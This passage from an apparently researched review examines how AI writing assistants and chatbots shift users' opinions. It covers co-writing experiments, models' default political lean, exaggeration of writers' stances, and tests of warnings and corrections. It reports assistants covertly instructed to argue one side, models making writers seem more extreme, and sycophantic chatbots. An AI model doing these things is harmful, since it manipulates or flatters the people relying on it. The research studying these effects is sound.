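The interviews depend on people's memory of their thinking. The replay and the short delay make forgetting less of a problem, but people do not always know where an idea came from. A participant who sees a suggestion just before her own sentence may assume that the suggestion led to the sentence. The interview guide could have encouraged this, since it included a question about where the idea for a sentence came from, with the suggestion as one possible source, and an instruction to let participants point out similarities between the sentence and the suggestion. All 19 participants wrote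 with an assistant, so the claim that suggestions displaced their own thinking relies on a comparison with theories of writing and with what they said they would otherwise have done.

### Why writers felt in control

The participants were confident that they had stayed in control of their writing. One noticed that their post had moved away from an initially neutral position but was comfortable with that, saying, "I can always change it." Another said they had not been influenced, since they had rejected some of the suggestions.

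The writers were right that they could reject or edit any suggestion, but this control applied only to the suggestions they saw. A writer does not know what she would have thought of if the suggestion had come ten seconds later. To judge how much the assistant influenced her, she would have to compare her post with the one she would have written alone, which does not exist. Researchers can make this comparison only between groups of people. A writer who had not been influenced would also say that she felt in control, so the feeling is weak evidence that the assistant did not influence her.

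The ability to edit is a limited safeguard because people edit what they notice and dislike, and the participants mostly noticed wording. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, editing did not stop readers from judging AI-assisted writers as more opinionated.

Feeling in control might even increase the influence. Bhat and colleagues cite research on self-persuasion, which finds that people are affected more by arguments they come up with or elaborate themselves than by arguments from others, especially when they feel free to decide. According to self-perception theory, this is because people who feel free when they write a sentence are more likely to conclude that they believe it than people who can blame pressure for what they wrote. This remains a conjecture about writing assistants, since the co-writing experiments did not test whether making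 people feel freer shifted their opinions more.

### Topics in the finished text

Bhat and colleagues checked the interviews against a larger sample, the logs of the 2023 experiment. They removed incomplete records and sessions with unusual timing, which left 1,291 of the original 1,506 participants. Of these, 829 had written with an assistant and 462 without one. The analysis adds detail about the earlier experiment but does not independently confirm it.

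Users took about 31% of their text from the assistant on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds compared with 269. Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds. Bhat and colleagues calculated that suggestions would have been visible for 72 seconds during the control group's pauses, and they attribute the remaining time to reading and evaluating them.

This fits the participants' descriptions of being interrupted, but the comparison of writing times does not adjust for post length. The reported significance test for the time saving also has 1,512 degrees of freedom, which is impossible for a regression on 1,291 sessions, so either the test or the description of its sample contains an error.

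The researchers then used language models to sort the suggestions and the participants' text into 20 topics, such as "addiction and distraction" or "connections with friends and family". People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable assistant wrote more about staying connected. Both groups covered a narrower range of ideas than people who wrote alone. Participants were randomly assigned to the groups, so this is good evidence that the assistants changed which topics the posts covered.

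The posts include accepted suggestions, so a relationship between the suggestions and the posts does not show whether people took up the topics in their own words. Bhat and colleagues therefore estimated that relationship twice, once for the whole post and once for only the text people typed themselves.

| Estimate | Whole post | Text people typed themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in a topic's share of the text when its share of the suggestions is 10 percentage points higher | 6.4 points | 2.4 points |
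| Additional words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing about a topic after at least one suggestion about it, relative to none | 3.97 times | 1.65 times |

By these figures, people typed about 44% of the additional words themselves. To illustrate the odds ratios, suppose that 20% of people who see no suggestion about loneliness write about it, which is odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 3.97 gives a probability of about 50% that the topic appears anywhere in the post, and multiplying them by 1.65 gives about 29% that the writer types something about it herself. All the estimates in the table are statistically significant.

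These are still correlations, and some of the influence may run from what people type to what the model suggests. A person who has just begun a sentence about loneliness is likely to get a suggestion about loneliness. The analysis totals each topic over the whole session, so it counts words typed before a suggestion the same as words typed after it. Some topics are also common in both people's writing and models' output. For these reasons, the odds for self-typed text could be above 1 even if the suggestions had no effect on what people typed. Comparing only the self-typed text across the three randomly assigned groups would be a firmer test.

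People can also write about a suggested topic without changing their minds. The participants who argued against their assistant took up its topics in order to disagree. Some topics suit either side, such as friends and family, which both assistants brought up. Bhat and colleagues compare the assistant's role to agenda-setting, the theory that news organisations influence which issues people consider important by choosing what to cover. Someone who has just written several sentences about addiction may have it in mind when a survey asks whether social media is good for society. Biased scanning would then connect the topics to the shift in opinions. The people in the logs all answered that survey question, so researchers could at least check whether those who typed more about the suggested topics gave answers closer to their assistant's side.

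A more direct test would change how the suggestions appear. Bhat and colleagues recommend that designers put suggestions that could alter a writer's topic or position in a sidebar, show them less often, and offer several alternatives. If interrupting writers is an important part of how the suggestions influence them, the same slanted arguments should have less effect in a sidebar than at the cursor. The researchers also expect that more neutral tools may interrupt writers, who may accept the suggestions just as easily, but they caution that the persuasive effect may depend on an assistant that takes a side as strongly as theirs did.

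## Experiments with ordinary models that were not told to take a side

The assistants in the co-writing experiments favoured one side because researchers had told them to. Most people who use commercial writing tools get assistants without such instructions, so the experiments may describe a misuse of AI rather than its everyday effect. Whether the results also apply to ordinary assistants depends on how far those assistants lean without being told to, and on whether a lean that comes from training is strong enough to change users' views.

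### How far ordinary models lean

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) measured which way models lean when asked for the kind of writing help that people actually request. They extracted 212 political issues and thousands of request templates, such as "write a blog about", from logs of real chatbot conversations. They combined these into requests that named an issue without asking for a side, and sent them to eight models that were current in November 2024. Another language model sorted the texts into five classes, from only positive to only negative.

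Every model had a clear default on at least 70% of the issues, meaning that at least half of its texts on each of those issues fell into the same class. This figure overstates how often the models took a side, because the default could be neutral. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had a clear default on 180 issues, but that default was neutral or ambivalent on 69 of them and positive or negative on the other 111, about half of all the issues. Some of those 111 were issues such as racism and domestic violence, on which few users would want a balanced text.

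The impact of social media on society, the topic of the 2023 experiment, was among the issues on which GPT-4o-mini was most reliably neutral, so an uninstructed assistant might have shown those participants no slant. But the models wrote against the death penalty far more often than for it, the same side researchers assigned to the assistant in the 2026 experiments. On 17 of 20 issues with matching voter data, the models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. The models differed little from one another, so switching to another company's assistant would rarely expose a user to the opposite slant.

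Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, placed 43 models on the scales that political scientists use for politicians and voters. These scales place two legislators close together if they usually vote the same way. The researchers asked each model to vote on 1,221 bills as a member of Congress, decide 1,749 court cases as a Supreme Court justice and answer 46 survey questions as a voter. The models mostly fell between the two parties in Congress on the main left–right dimension, but all of them were on the Democratic side when compared with 60,000 survey respondents.

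A model's overall position can hide opposite leans on different topics. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Models' political lean seems to come largely from the late stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three model families before and after this stage. The raw versions were mostly near the political centre, while the chatbot versions were close to strong Democrats.

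A survey forces a choice that a chatbot can avoid in conversation, so Aldahoul and colleagues also examined 883 political questions from logs of real ChatGPT use. Three language models judged ChatGPT's original answers, and by majority vote rated 80.8% neutral, 12.8% liberal and 6.5% conservative. The researchers then put the same questions to five newer models from other companies. Each gave more liberal than conservative answers, by 7.1 to 23.5 percentage points, but at least 64% of each model's answers were neutral. The ratings are rough, since the judges often disagreed (average kappa 0.38) and may share the political lean of the answers they rated.

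### Steered and unsteered conversations

Aldahoul and colleagues next tested whether these leans influence people. They asked 1,523 US adults to support or oppose four policy proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers picked the models whose survey answers had been the most liberal and the most conservative. They then randomly assigned each participant either to discuss the proposal with one of these models for three minutes before answering, or to answer without a conversation, with a separate assignment for each topic.

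Some of the chatbots had hidden instructions to argue for one side. Others ran on the same models but had instructions only to stay on topic and behave naturally. A separate chatbot had instructions to present both sides.

Across all conversations with left- or right-leaning models, people moved toward the model's side by an average of 3.5 percentage points, which the researchers note is more than campaign advertisements typically achieve. The breakdown points to a different conclusion from the one the average alone suggests, which is that ordinary chatbots shift opinions.

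| Comparison | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Average shift toward the model's side |
|---|---|---|
| All left- and right-leaning chatbots | 1.48 (1.28 to 1.72) | 3.5 points |
| Unsteered chatbots only | 0.98 (0.82 to 1.17) | −0.2 points |
| Steered chatbots relative to unsteered ones | 3.36 (2.46 to 4.61) | 10.6 points more |

The steered conversations account for the entire 3.5-point average. If about 35% of the conversations were steered, the average would be 0.35 × 10.4 + 0.65 × (−0.2) = 3.5 points, which fits a design that deliberately assigned more people to unsteered chatbots. A different mix would have produced a different average, so 3.5 points is not the effect of any chatbot a person might use.

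For unsteered chatbots, the gap between left- and right-leaning ones was not significant, and the data rule out a large gap but not one of a few percentage points. Before collecting the data, the researchers set the smallest effect of interest at an odds ratio of 1.25 for one side, or about 1.56 (1.25 × 1.25) for the gap between the two. The upper end of the interval is only 1.17. If half of the people who talked to left-leaning chatbots chose the conservative answer, an odds ratio of 1.17 would mean that about 54% of those who talked to right-leaning ones did.

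They also make it implausible that either the left-leaning or the right-leaning unsteered chatbots had as much influence as the instructed writing assistants in 2023. The effect of those assistants was about d = 0.2 in each direction, or an odds ratio of roughly 1.4. (A standard conversion multiplies d by π/√3 to get the logarithm of the odds ratio.)

This does not show that a mild slant is harmless, because the unsteered chatbots may hardly have shown one. The researchers classified them by their survey answers, and a model that picks "oppose" when it has to choose may set out both sides in a conversation. The right-leaning chatbots were also conservative mainly compared with other models. About half of the models' positions on single issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, while only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. If both groups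 of chatbots leaned left, comparing them would hide any influence they shared. But the left-leaning ones had no detectable effect even when compared with a balanced chatbot or no conversation (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.19).

The experiment is good evidence that a model's lean on a survey does not by itself predict its influence in a short chat. It is weaker evidence about writing assistants, since the 2026 experiments suggest that the way arguments appear affects their influence. A slant too weak to influence people in a chat might still influence them through suggestions that appear as they write. Testing this would take a co-writing experiment with a model that was not told to take a side, on topics where its default position is known.

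### Small effects from unprompted slant

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the result for unsteered chatbots. In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), 695 registered US voters discussed Joe Biden and Donald Trump with one of three models over five exchanges. The researchers did not tell the models whom to favour, but all three favoured Biden. His lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points because 36 people, half of them initially neutral, changed their vote. Participants also divided 100% between the candidates, and Biden's average share rose from 50.8% to 52.4%.

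These models were not quite ordinary, because their hidden instructions required every response to include the model's own subjective thoughts on the candidates' policies. The researchers made the models take a side but did not choose which one. The three models raised Biden's share by 1.5 to 2.3 points relative to a control group of 240 people who wrote about the candidates without AI. GPT-4 had the largest estimated effect, although it leaned least toward Biden. Potter and colleagues recruited most of the control group on different days from the chatbot users, which makes the comparison weaker than full random assignment. They also caution that they cannot say which aspect of the conversations changed people's minds.

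A study of historical summaries is closer to latent persuasion, because participants did not discuss their opinions with anyone. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, asked 1,912 Americans to read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's accounts and others read accurate summaries by GPT-4o. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. Those who read GPT-4o's default summaries gave slightly more liberal answers than those who read Wikipedia (d = 0.14). Summaries that GPT-4o was told to write from a liberal perspective had twice the effect (d = 0.28).

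An effect of d = 0.14 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.29. This is slightly above the largest effect consistent with Aldahoul and colleagues' data on left-leaning unsteered chatbots, so the different scales do not explain the disagreement. The results may differ because a summary gives every reader the same framing throughout, whereas a conversation follows the user's questions. People may also have less settled opinions on strikes than on guns or taxes. Shu and colleagues tested only two events, and part of the effect could come from the framing of the Wikipedia text used for comparison. Their result still shows that a model can influence readers a little without being told to take a side.

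An ordinary assistant may also lean toward whatever its user already thinks, a tendency called sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to work out a hidden rule for number sequences. Those who used an unmodified GPT chatbot became more confident as they went (d = 0.24), but people who instead saw randomly chosen examples found the rule nearly five times as often. But a chatbot's agreement does not always push people further in their original direction. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that talking to a chatbot led people who had initially leaned in opposite directions to make more similar choices.

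None of this research links the slant of a deployed assistant to the opinions of its regular users. The experiments cover single sessions, and the ChatGPT logs don't record what users thought afterwards. Comparing the users of two assistants would not show whether the assistants influenced them, since liberals and conservatives may prefer different products. Model updates would allow a better test because they can change an assistant's slant. In the logs, the share of liberal answers exceeded the share of conservative ones by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 for GPT-4. Researchers could survey the same users before and after such a change to see whether their opinions moved with it.

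### How an ordinary assistant changes a writer's apparent view

An assistant that favours neither side can still misrepresent the person using it. In the main study of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, 1,501 British adults each rated their agreement with three political propositions from 0 to 100, and for each one listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three leading models of mid-2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then wrote its own paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the model's version until it reflected their own opinion.

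Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually lightly. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. Convenience is unlikely to explain this preference, because they had already written their own paragraph.

The researchers then showed both kinds of paragraph to 10,017 readers without mentioning AI. On scales from 0 to 100, readers rated the same writers 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions and 7.8 points more confident when AI had helped. Readers' impressions also matched what writers had reported about themselves less closely for the AI-assisted paragraphs, which suggests that AI was not simply helping people express strong views they had failed to put into words.

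The distortion was smaller when the model had the writer's full paragraph. Across 20 scales, which also covered qualities such as clarity and friendliness, readers' ratings changed by an average of 10.2 points when the model had only the list of reasons. They changed by 6.0 points when it was asked to "improve" the writer's paragraph and by 4.8 when it was asked to "rewrite" it.

Mild supporters and mild opponents of a policy both come across as holding stronger views than they do, which is different from a shift to the left or right. Over many posts the two exaggerations could cancel out, so that readers get a fair idea of the average opinion but overestimate how much people disagree.

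The study shows a change in how writers' views appear, but the researchers do not report whether the views themselves changed. Writers rated their agreement before they saw the AI paragraph. Self-perception theory suggests that their agreement might have changed afterwards, since they had approved a stronger statement than they would have written. They might equally have accepted the paragraph as good enough and kept their original opinion. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by asking writers to rate their agreement again and comparing the results with those of people who had edited only their own text.

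In a follow-up with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' own views toward the position in the text by 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than human paragraphs did. In another follow-up, 802 readers each received 20 pence per paragraph and decided how much to give to its writer, knowing that the amount would triple and the writer could return some of it. They gave AI-assisted writers 1.56 pence more, a sign of greater trust.

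Both effects were larger when AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer more. The most distorted paragraphs had an advantage over human writing of 2.87 points in persuasion and 2.49 pence in trust, while the least distorted had no significant advantage in persuasion and only 0.58 pence in trust. The researchers selected paragraphs by their average distortion across all 20 scales, and the largest change in the main study was that AI-assisted text seemed more informative (23.4 points), so this result does not mean that seeming extreme makes writers persuasive. AI also changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so some of the advantage may come from comparing competent writing with poor writing.

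### Corrections inside the model

Warnings to writers had made no reliable difference to what they accepted, so the researchers tried to reduce the exaggeration in the model itself. They recruited 769 new writers and 2,543 readers, and gave the models only the writers' lists of reasons. In one approach, they added 113 words to the model's instructions, explaining that AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and telling the model to preserve the writer's stance. The exaggeration was 6.2 points with this text and 7.4 points without it (p = .08), so the instruction may have helped slightly, but most of the exaggeration remained.

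The researchers did not test why the instruction failed. One likely reason is that preserving a stance requires estimating how strong the writer's own paragraph would have seemed to readers, and the model had only a few bullet points to judge from. The exaggeration may also be hard to separate from a confident, clear style, which the researchers suspect models acquire because training rewards the answers people prefer.

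The researchers supplied the missing information with a method called reranking. They used the ratings from the main study to train two scoring models. One predicted where readers would place the opinion in an AI paragraph on the 0 to 100 scale, and the other used the writer's reasons to predict where readers would have placed the writer's own paragraph. The assistant then generated ten versions, and the system chose the one whose predicted distance from the middle of the scale best matched the distance predicted for the writer's own paragraph. The system penalised exaggeration about one and a half times as heavily as understatement (weights of 0.688 and 0.448), because more writers objected to seeming too extreme than to seeming too moderate.

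Suppose a writer's own paragraph would score 70, which is 20 points from the middle. A version that scores 80 is 10 points too extreme, so its penalty is 10 × 0.688 = 6.9. A version that scores 58 is 12 points too moderate, so its penalty is 12 × 0.448 = 5.4. The system would choose the moderate version even though it is further from the writer's score.

Reranking cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers then preferred the AI paragraph to their own in only 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% without the correction. It also removed about 27% of the boost to apparent confidence and clarity, qualities that writers valued. Readers tend to see confident writers as more extreme, so correcting the exaggeration also affects how confident writers seem. The only company to make this change would risk losing users to less accurate assistants.

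Reranking corrects exaggeration but not a one-sided slant. It counts only the distance from the middle and ignores the direction, so a paragraph that scored 30 instead of 70 would receive no penalty, though a model that has the writer's reasons will rarely reverse her position. Correcting a lean to the left or right would also require a target. An individual writer's own view can be the target, but Aldahoul and colleagues point out that political neutrality has no agreed definition.

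Potter and colleagues tried to reduce the left lean of two of Meta's Llama models. They compared the models' internal activity when they answered as a politically independent person and as a typical Democrat, then shifted the activity toward the independent pattern. The models' responses leaned less to the left, but the researchers did not test whether this changed the models' influence on users.

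In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, people who talked to a chatbot instructed to present both sides gave much the same answers as people who talked to no chatbot (odds ratio 1.03, 90% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.27). The interval extends slightly beyond 1.25, the smallest shift toward one side that the researchers considered meaningful, so a small influence remains possible. The unsteered chatbots had no detectable effect either, so the experiment cannot show whether the balancing instruction removed any influence.

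## Experiments that warn the writer

People who used an assistant in the co-writing experiments knew they were using one, because Jakesch and colleagues presented it openly as a tool. Their opinions still shifted, so knowing that AI is involved does not protect a writer. Most of them thought the suggestions were balanced, so a warning about slant would have given them new information. Two teams have tested notices to people writing with AI. One measured the writers' opinions, and the other measured whether writers edited the model's text and whether they preferred it to their own.

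### What correcting for a bias requires

In *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke discuss unwanted influences on judgement that people often do not notice. To correct for such an influence, a person has to be aware of it, want to correct for it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust her response.

Suppose a woman would have rated social media 50 out of 100 after writing alone, but her assistant moved her to 56. To undo the influence, she has to subtract 6 points. If she subtracts only 2 because she believes the assistant had little effect, most of the influence remains. If she subtracts 15, she ends at 41, which is further from her unassisted opinion than if she had done nothing. A slant warning alerts her to a possible influence, and a directed one shows her which way to adjust, but neither shows her how much to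 adjust or gives her a reason to care.

In a passage quoted in the blog post *Overcoming Bias*, Wilson and Brekke report that making people aware of a bias eliminated it in some of the studies they reviewed, while in others people corrected too little, too much or not at all. One example is priming, in which a recently activated idea influences a later judgement. People who have just been thinking about kindness tend to rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. When they realise that something arbitrary put kindness in their minds, they often overcorrect and rate the stranger as less kind than they would have without the priming.

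An adviser with a conflict of interest is a closer parallel to a slanted assistant. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict did not discount the advice nearly enough. These people had a specific reason to distrust the adviser but still lacked a good estimate of the bias.

### What earlier research on warnings would predict

Research on forewarning, or telling people in advance that someone will try to persuade them, gives more reason for optimism. In a 1998 meta-analysis, Benoit combined the results of 12 experiments and found that warned participants were less persuaded than unwarned ones, with an average correlation of 0.18 (about d = 0.37). If warnings reduce persuasion by a fixed amount, one of that strength would remove most or all of the shift in the co-writing experiments, but they may instead reduce it by a proportion.

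*Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) reports two larger meta-analyses, one of opinions measured before the persuasive message and one of opinions measured after it. Warnings generally made people resist the message once they had received it. Before the message, a warning's effect depended on the topic. People strengthened their existing views when the topic had immediate consequences for them, but on less involving topics they moved toward the position they expected to hear, presumably because agreeing early spared them from feeling gullible later.

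There are two main explanations for the resistance. According to reactance theory, people reject a message because an announced attempt to change their minds threatens their freedom to hold an opinion. The other is that a warning leads people to think of arguments for their own side and against the coming message. Wood and Quinn reason that if the second explanation is right, a warning should produce less resistance in people who are distracted or short of time.

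That gives reason to doubt that a warning would protect writers, who are busy composing their own text. The studies in the two meta-analyses also used messages that opposed the recipients' views, so warned people had a position to defend. A writer with mixed feelings has less to defend, and she agrees with many of the suggestions she sees. She would also have to stay on guard through many suggestions, whereas participants in a typical forewarning study awaited a single message.

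Sterling Williams-Ceci and her colleagues nevertheless expected their warning to work. She told Dolan that participants in the team's first experiment had mostly failed to recognise the bias, so pointing it out seemed likely to help, and that similar measures had succeeded against misinformation. However, a 2024 paper by Williams-Ceci, Michael Macy and Mor Naaman reported that warning banners on search results may backfire.

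Debriefing works less well than its routine use in psychology might suggest. In *Enhancing misinformation correction*, 504 of 876 participants shifted their opinion at least half a point toward a piece of misinformation after seeing it. After the researchers retracted the misinformation, 364 of those 504 (72%) still held an opinion at least half a point from where they had started. The effect of slanted suggestions may be even harder to undo, because many of them are true and leave nothing to retract.

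### The warning and the debriefing in 2026

Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested both kinds of notice in the second of their 2026 experiments, for which they had recorded opinions weeks in advance. Some participants who used the slanted assistant received a warning before they started writing, and others a debriefing immediately after they finished.

Neither notice reduced the movement toward the assistant's side. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was "very surprised" by the failure of the warning.

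Press accounts give conflicting descriptions of the notices. Scientific American describes a warning that participants might be exposed to misinformation. Science News compares the notices to the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Dolan describes an explicit warning about the tool's bias.

The researchers' statements support Dolan's description. Naaman, the senior author, told Scientific American that the team told people "to be careful, that the AI is going to be (or was) biased." Williams-Ceci described the idea to Dolan as "simply alerting people to the fact that the suggestions had a bias." The accounts would all be partly right if the notice mentioned both inaccuracy and bias. The notice is best regarded as a warning about slant, though it probably didn't say which way the assistant leaned, since neither researcher mentions telling participants that.

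The wording matters because the two warnings call for different checks. Someone who expects misinformation will check whether each suggestion is true, but Bhat and colleagues' interviews showed that many slanted suggestions pass that check. Someone who expects bias has a reason to ask what the assistant is leaving out, which is more useful but much harder to work out in the middle of a sentence.

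### Disclaimers about exaggeration

The other test is a follow-up experiment in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*. In the main study, writers had accepted AI paragraphs that made them seem more extreme, although most disliked the idea. When asked whether they were "okay with" AI making their political stance seem more extreme, their average answer was 35 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 81 for AI making their writing clearer. The researchers considered that writers might not know AI has this effect, or might know and accept it for the sake of better prose. If they did not know, telling them should change what they do.

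The researchers recruited 669 new writers in Britain in late 2025. They followed the main study's procedure, with three propositions per writer, but also showed most writers a pop-up disclaimer. These writers had to acknowledge it before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own.

The disclaimer had three versions. One, shown to 154 writers, described the two effects that writers in the main study had liked least, seeming more extreme and seeming less open to changing one's mind. Another, shown to 160, described the two they had liked best, clearer and more relevant writing. The third, shown to 185, described all four effects, and another 170 writers saw no disclaimer. The researchers used several versions so they could tell whether a change in behaviour came from learning about unwelcome effects, welcome ones or AI's effects in general.

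Writers who saw no disclaimer edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own in 57.8% of cases. None of the disclaimers reliably changed either figure. The researchers conclude that writers probably don't accept the exaggeration out of ignorance.

This is evidence about which text people accept, but not about whether a disclaimer protects their opinions. The researchers also did not ask readers to rate the paragraphs from this experiment, so they could have missed a change in the quality of the edits. The main measure recorded only whether a writer edited a paragraph, so a warned writer who softened "must" to "should" would count the same as an unwarned writer who corrected a spelling.

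The disclaimers were also hard for writers to act on. "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme" describes the direction of a general tendency, not the AI's effect on a particular paragraph. The average exaggeration in the main study was small, and it depended on how readers the writer never met perceived the text. To correct for it, she would have to estimate how strangers would judge her own paragraph and the AI version, then find the words responsible for the difference. A writer could believe the disclaimer and object to the effect, but still see nothing to change.

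*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* suggests that measures aimed at users cannot stop unwelcome distortions from spreading, but it tested only one style of pop-up disclaimer, which is too little evidence for that conclusion. Another measure aimed at users, an editor that shows writers how readers would probably rate each version, would supply the information that the disclaimers lacked.

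### Small effects that the experiments could miss

Neither experiment was large enough to exclude a modest benefit. Williams-Ceci told Dolan at one point that the notices had not "made any dent" in the shift, and at another that they "didn't reliably reduce" it. The second statement is safer because it allows for a small reduction that the experiments could not distinguish from chance.

The published descriptions do not give the size of each group. If Williams-Ceci and colleagues divided their 1,097 participants equally among four groups (writing alone, using the assistant, using it after a warning, and using it before a debriefing), each group would contain about 274 people. The standard error of the difference between two such groups would be √(2/274), or 0.085 standard deviations. The experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors,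 or d = 0.24.

The influence was probably between d = 0.33 and d = 0.5, if the half-point shift in the first experiment is a guide. A warning would therefore have had to remove half to three-quarters of that influence for the researchers to be likely to detect its effect, though the earlier opinion ratings may have made the comparison somewhat more precise. The researchers would almost certainly have detected a warning as strong as the average in Benoit's meta-analysis, but they would have missed a warning half that strong more than 40% of the time.

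The disclaimer experiment has a similar limit. The 170 writers without a disclaimer produced about 510 pairs of paragraphs, and the 154 who read about the unwelcome effects produced about 460. Even if every paragraph were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference in edit rates would be about 5 percentage points. The actual margin is wider because some people edit everything and others edit nothing. A disclaimer that raised the edit rate from 23% to 27% could easily have produced a non-significant result.

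Given these calculations, it is unreasonable to say that warnings have no effect on writers. But the calculations don't show that warnings are an adequate safeguard, because even if a notice halved a slanted assistant's influence, most of the cause for concern would remain.

### Why the notices may have failed

The simplest explanation for the 2026 result is that people don't know which way to correct when a warning doesn't say which way the AI is biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison's research on chatbots gives this some support, since people were less persuaded after learning that the model was biased against their own side. But that warning also gave participants a partisan reason to resist, so naming the direction of the bias may not have been the only reason it worked.

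Not knowing the direction of the bias is a less convincing explanation for why the debriefing failed. By then, participants had seen a series of suggestions against the death penalty or in favour of fracking, so once they learned that the assistant was biased, they only had to remember what it had suggested. Even the people warned in advance could have worked out the direction from the first few suggestions, provided they understood "bias" to mean taking one side of the question. Some may have looked for racial or gender stereotypes instead and found none.

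Writers may also regard the text as their own and see no influence to correct. Naaman told AIhub in 2023 that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" but like expressing one's own thoughts with some help. Writers would then see a warning about the assistant as irrelevant to a sentence they had read, approved and perhaps reworded. This fits the disclaimer experiment, in which people who objected to exaggeration in principle endorsed paragraphs that probably contained it. It fits less well with the 2026 experiments, in which people who accepted no suggestions shifted their views anyway, unless they too had come to think of the assistant's topics as their own ideas.

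The failure of the notices is also evidence about how the influence works. If self-perception theory is right, learning that a biased assistant shaped the text should make writers less inclined to infer their opinions from it, as the larger payment did for Bem's listeners. The debriefing gave writers this outside explanation, but their opinions did not change afterward. This is weak evidence against self-perception, although writers who were sure they had stayed in control would not have accepted the explanation.

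Biased scanning predicts the result more naturally, because a notice about bias doesn't remove the assistant's arguments from the writer's mind or supply the ones she would otherwise have thought of.

The timing of the warning may also matter. Participants read it once before starting a task that took up their attention. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team wonders whether people need to see a notice "in the moment, alongside the biased suggestions."

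### Notices that nobody has tested on writers

Researchers could test several notices to separate these explanations. Each test would need a group that writes without the assistant, to show whether warned writers overcorrect, and a group that receives the undirected warning already tested.

| Notice | What it adds | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that names the side the assistant favours | The direction of the bias | A smaller shift than after the undirected warning |
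| A mark on each slanted suggestion as it appears | A reminder when the writer is deciding | A smaller shift than when the same words appear once, at the start |
| Highlighting of the assistant's words in the finished text, before the survey | A boundary between the writer's words and the model's | A reduction mainly among people who accepted suggestions |
| A debriefing that includes arguments for the other side | The points the assistant left out | A smaller shift than after a debriefing alone |

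Marking suggestions is the test closest to the team's own proposal, but if the mark also named a side, it would change both what the warning says and how often it appears. Researchers could separate these effects by varying whether the warning names a side and whether it appears once or beside every suggestion. They would also need a neutral mark for comparison, such as "AI suggestion," because any label at the cursor might irritate people into ignoring the assistant.

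Marking a single suggestion is also a problem because a sentence about keeping in touch with distant friends is not slanted on its own. A running count, such as "nine of the last ten suggestions favoured social media," would describe the bias more accurately and show the writer roughly how large it is.

The debriefing could follow *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, which describes two ways to add opposing arguments to a retraction. In counter-explanation, participants write at least three arguments for the opposite conclusion. In counter-speech, they read three such arguments and spend time considering them. These arguments can persuade people whether or not they have used a slanted assistant, so some of the people who wrote without an assistant would have to receive them too. Otherwise, the arguments' ordinary persuasive effect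 could be mistaken for a correction of the assistant's influence.

Sample size would matter as much as the wording of the notice. If an assistant shifted users' views by d = 0.4 and a notice removed a quarter of that shift, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the notice's effect. That is more people than took part in the entire 2026 experiment with warnings.

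Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the "seed" of the idea is his. This precaution would give writers their own version to compare with the assistant's, which a warning does not. People in the disclaimer experiment had also written their own paragraphs first, but most of the time they still chose the model's. Their choices don't show whether writing first keeps people's opinions closer to the original than starting with the assistant does. A co-writing experiment could test this by varying when the suggestions begin.

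## Experiments that label a text as AI-generated for its readers

Readers of a finished post don't see the writer using an assistant, so an authorship label may be their only sign that a model was involved. Most studies of such labels measure how credible readers find a text or how much they trust its author. Fewer experiments measure whether a label changes the views readers form on the subject, and only those show whether it reduces the text's influence.

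### One message under three labels

Gallegos and colleagues measured readers' opinions directly in a July 2024 experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026. They looked for topics on which people would be easy to persuade, because a label can't reduce a message's influence if the message has none. They randomly drew four claims from a set of 56 about emerging issues: that geoengineering is too risky to consider, that importing drugs endangers safety controls and the domestic industry, that colleges should pay athletes salaries, and that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts.

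GPT-4o wrote a message of about 100 words in favour of each claim. The researchers asked it for two expert sources of data and a quotation from an expert, and they corrected its factual errors by hand. The message on college athletes, for instance, puts the 2019 revenue of college sports at $18.9 billion and quotes a former player who became a television analyst.

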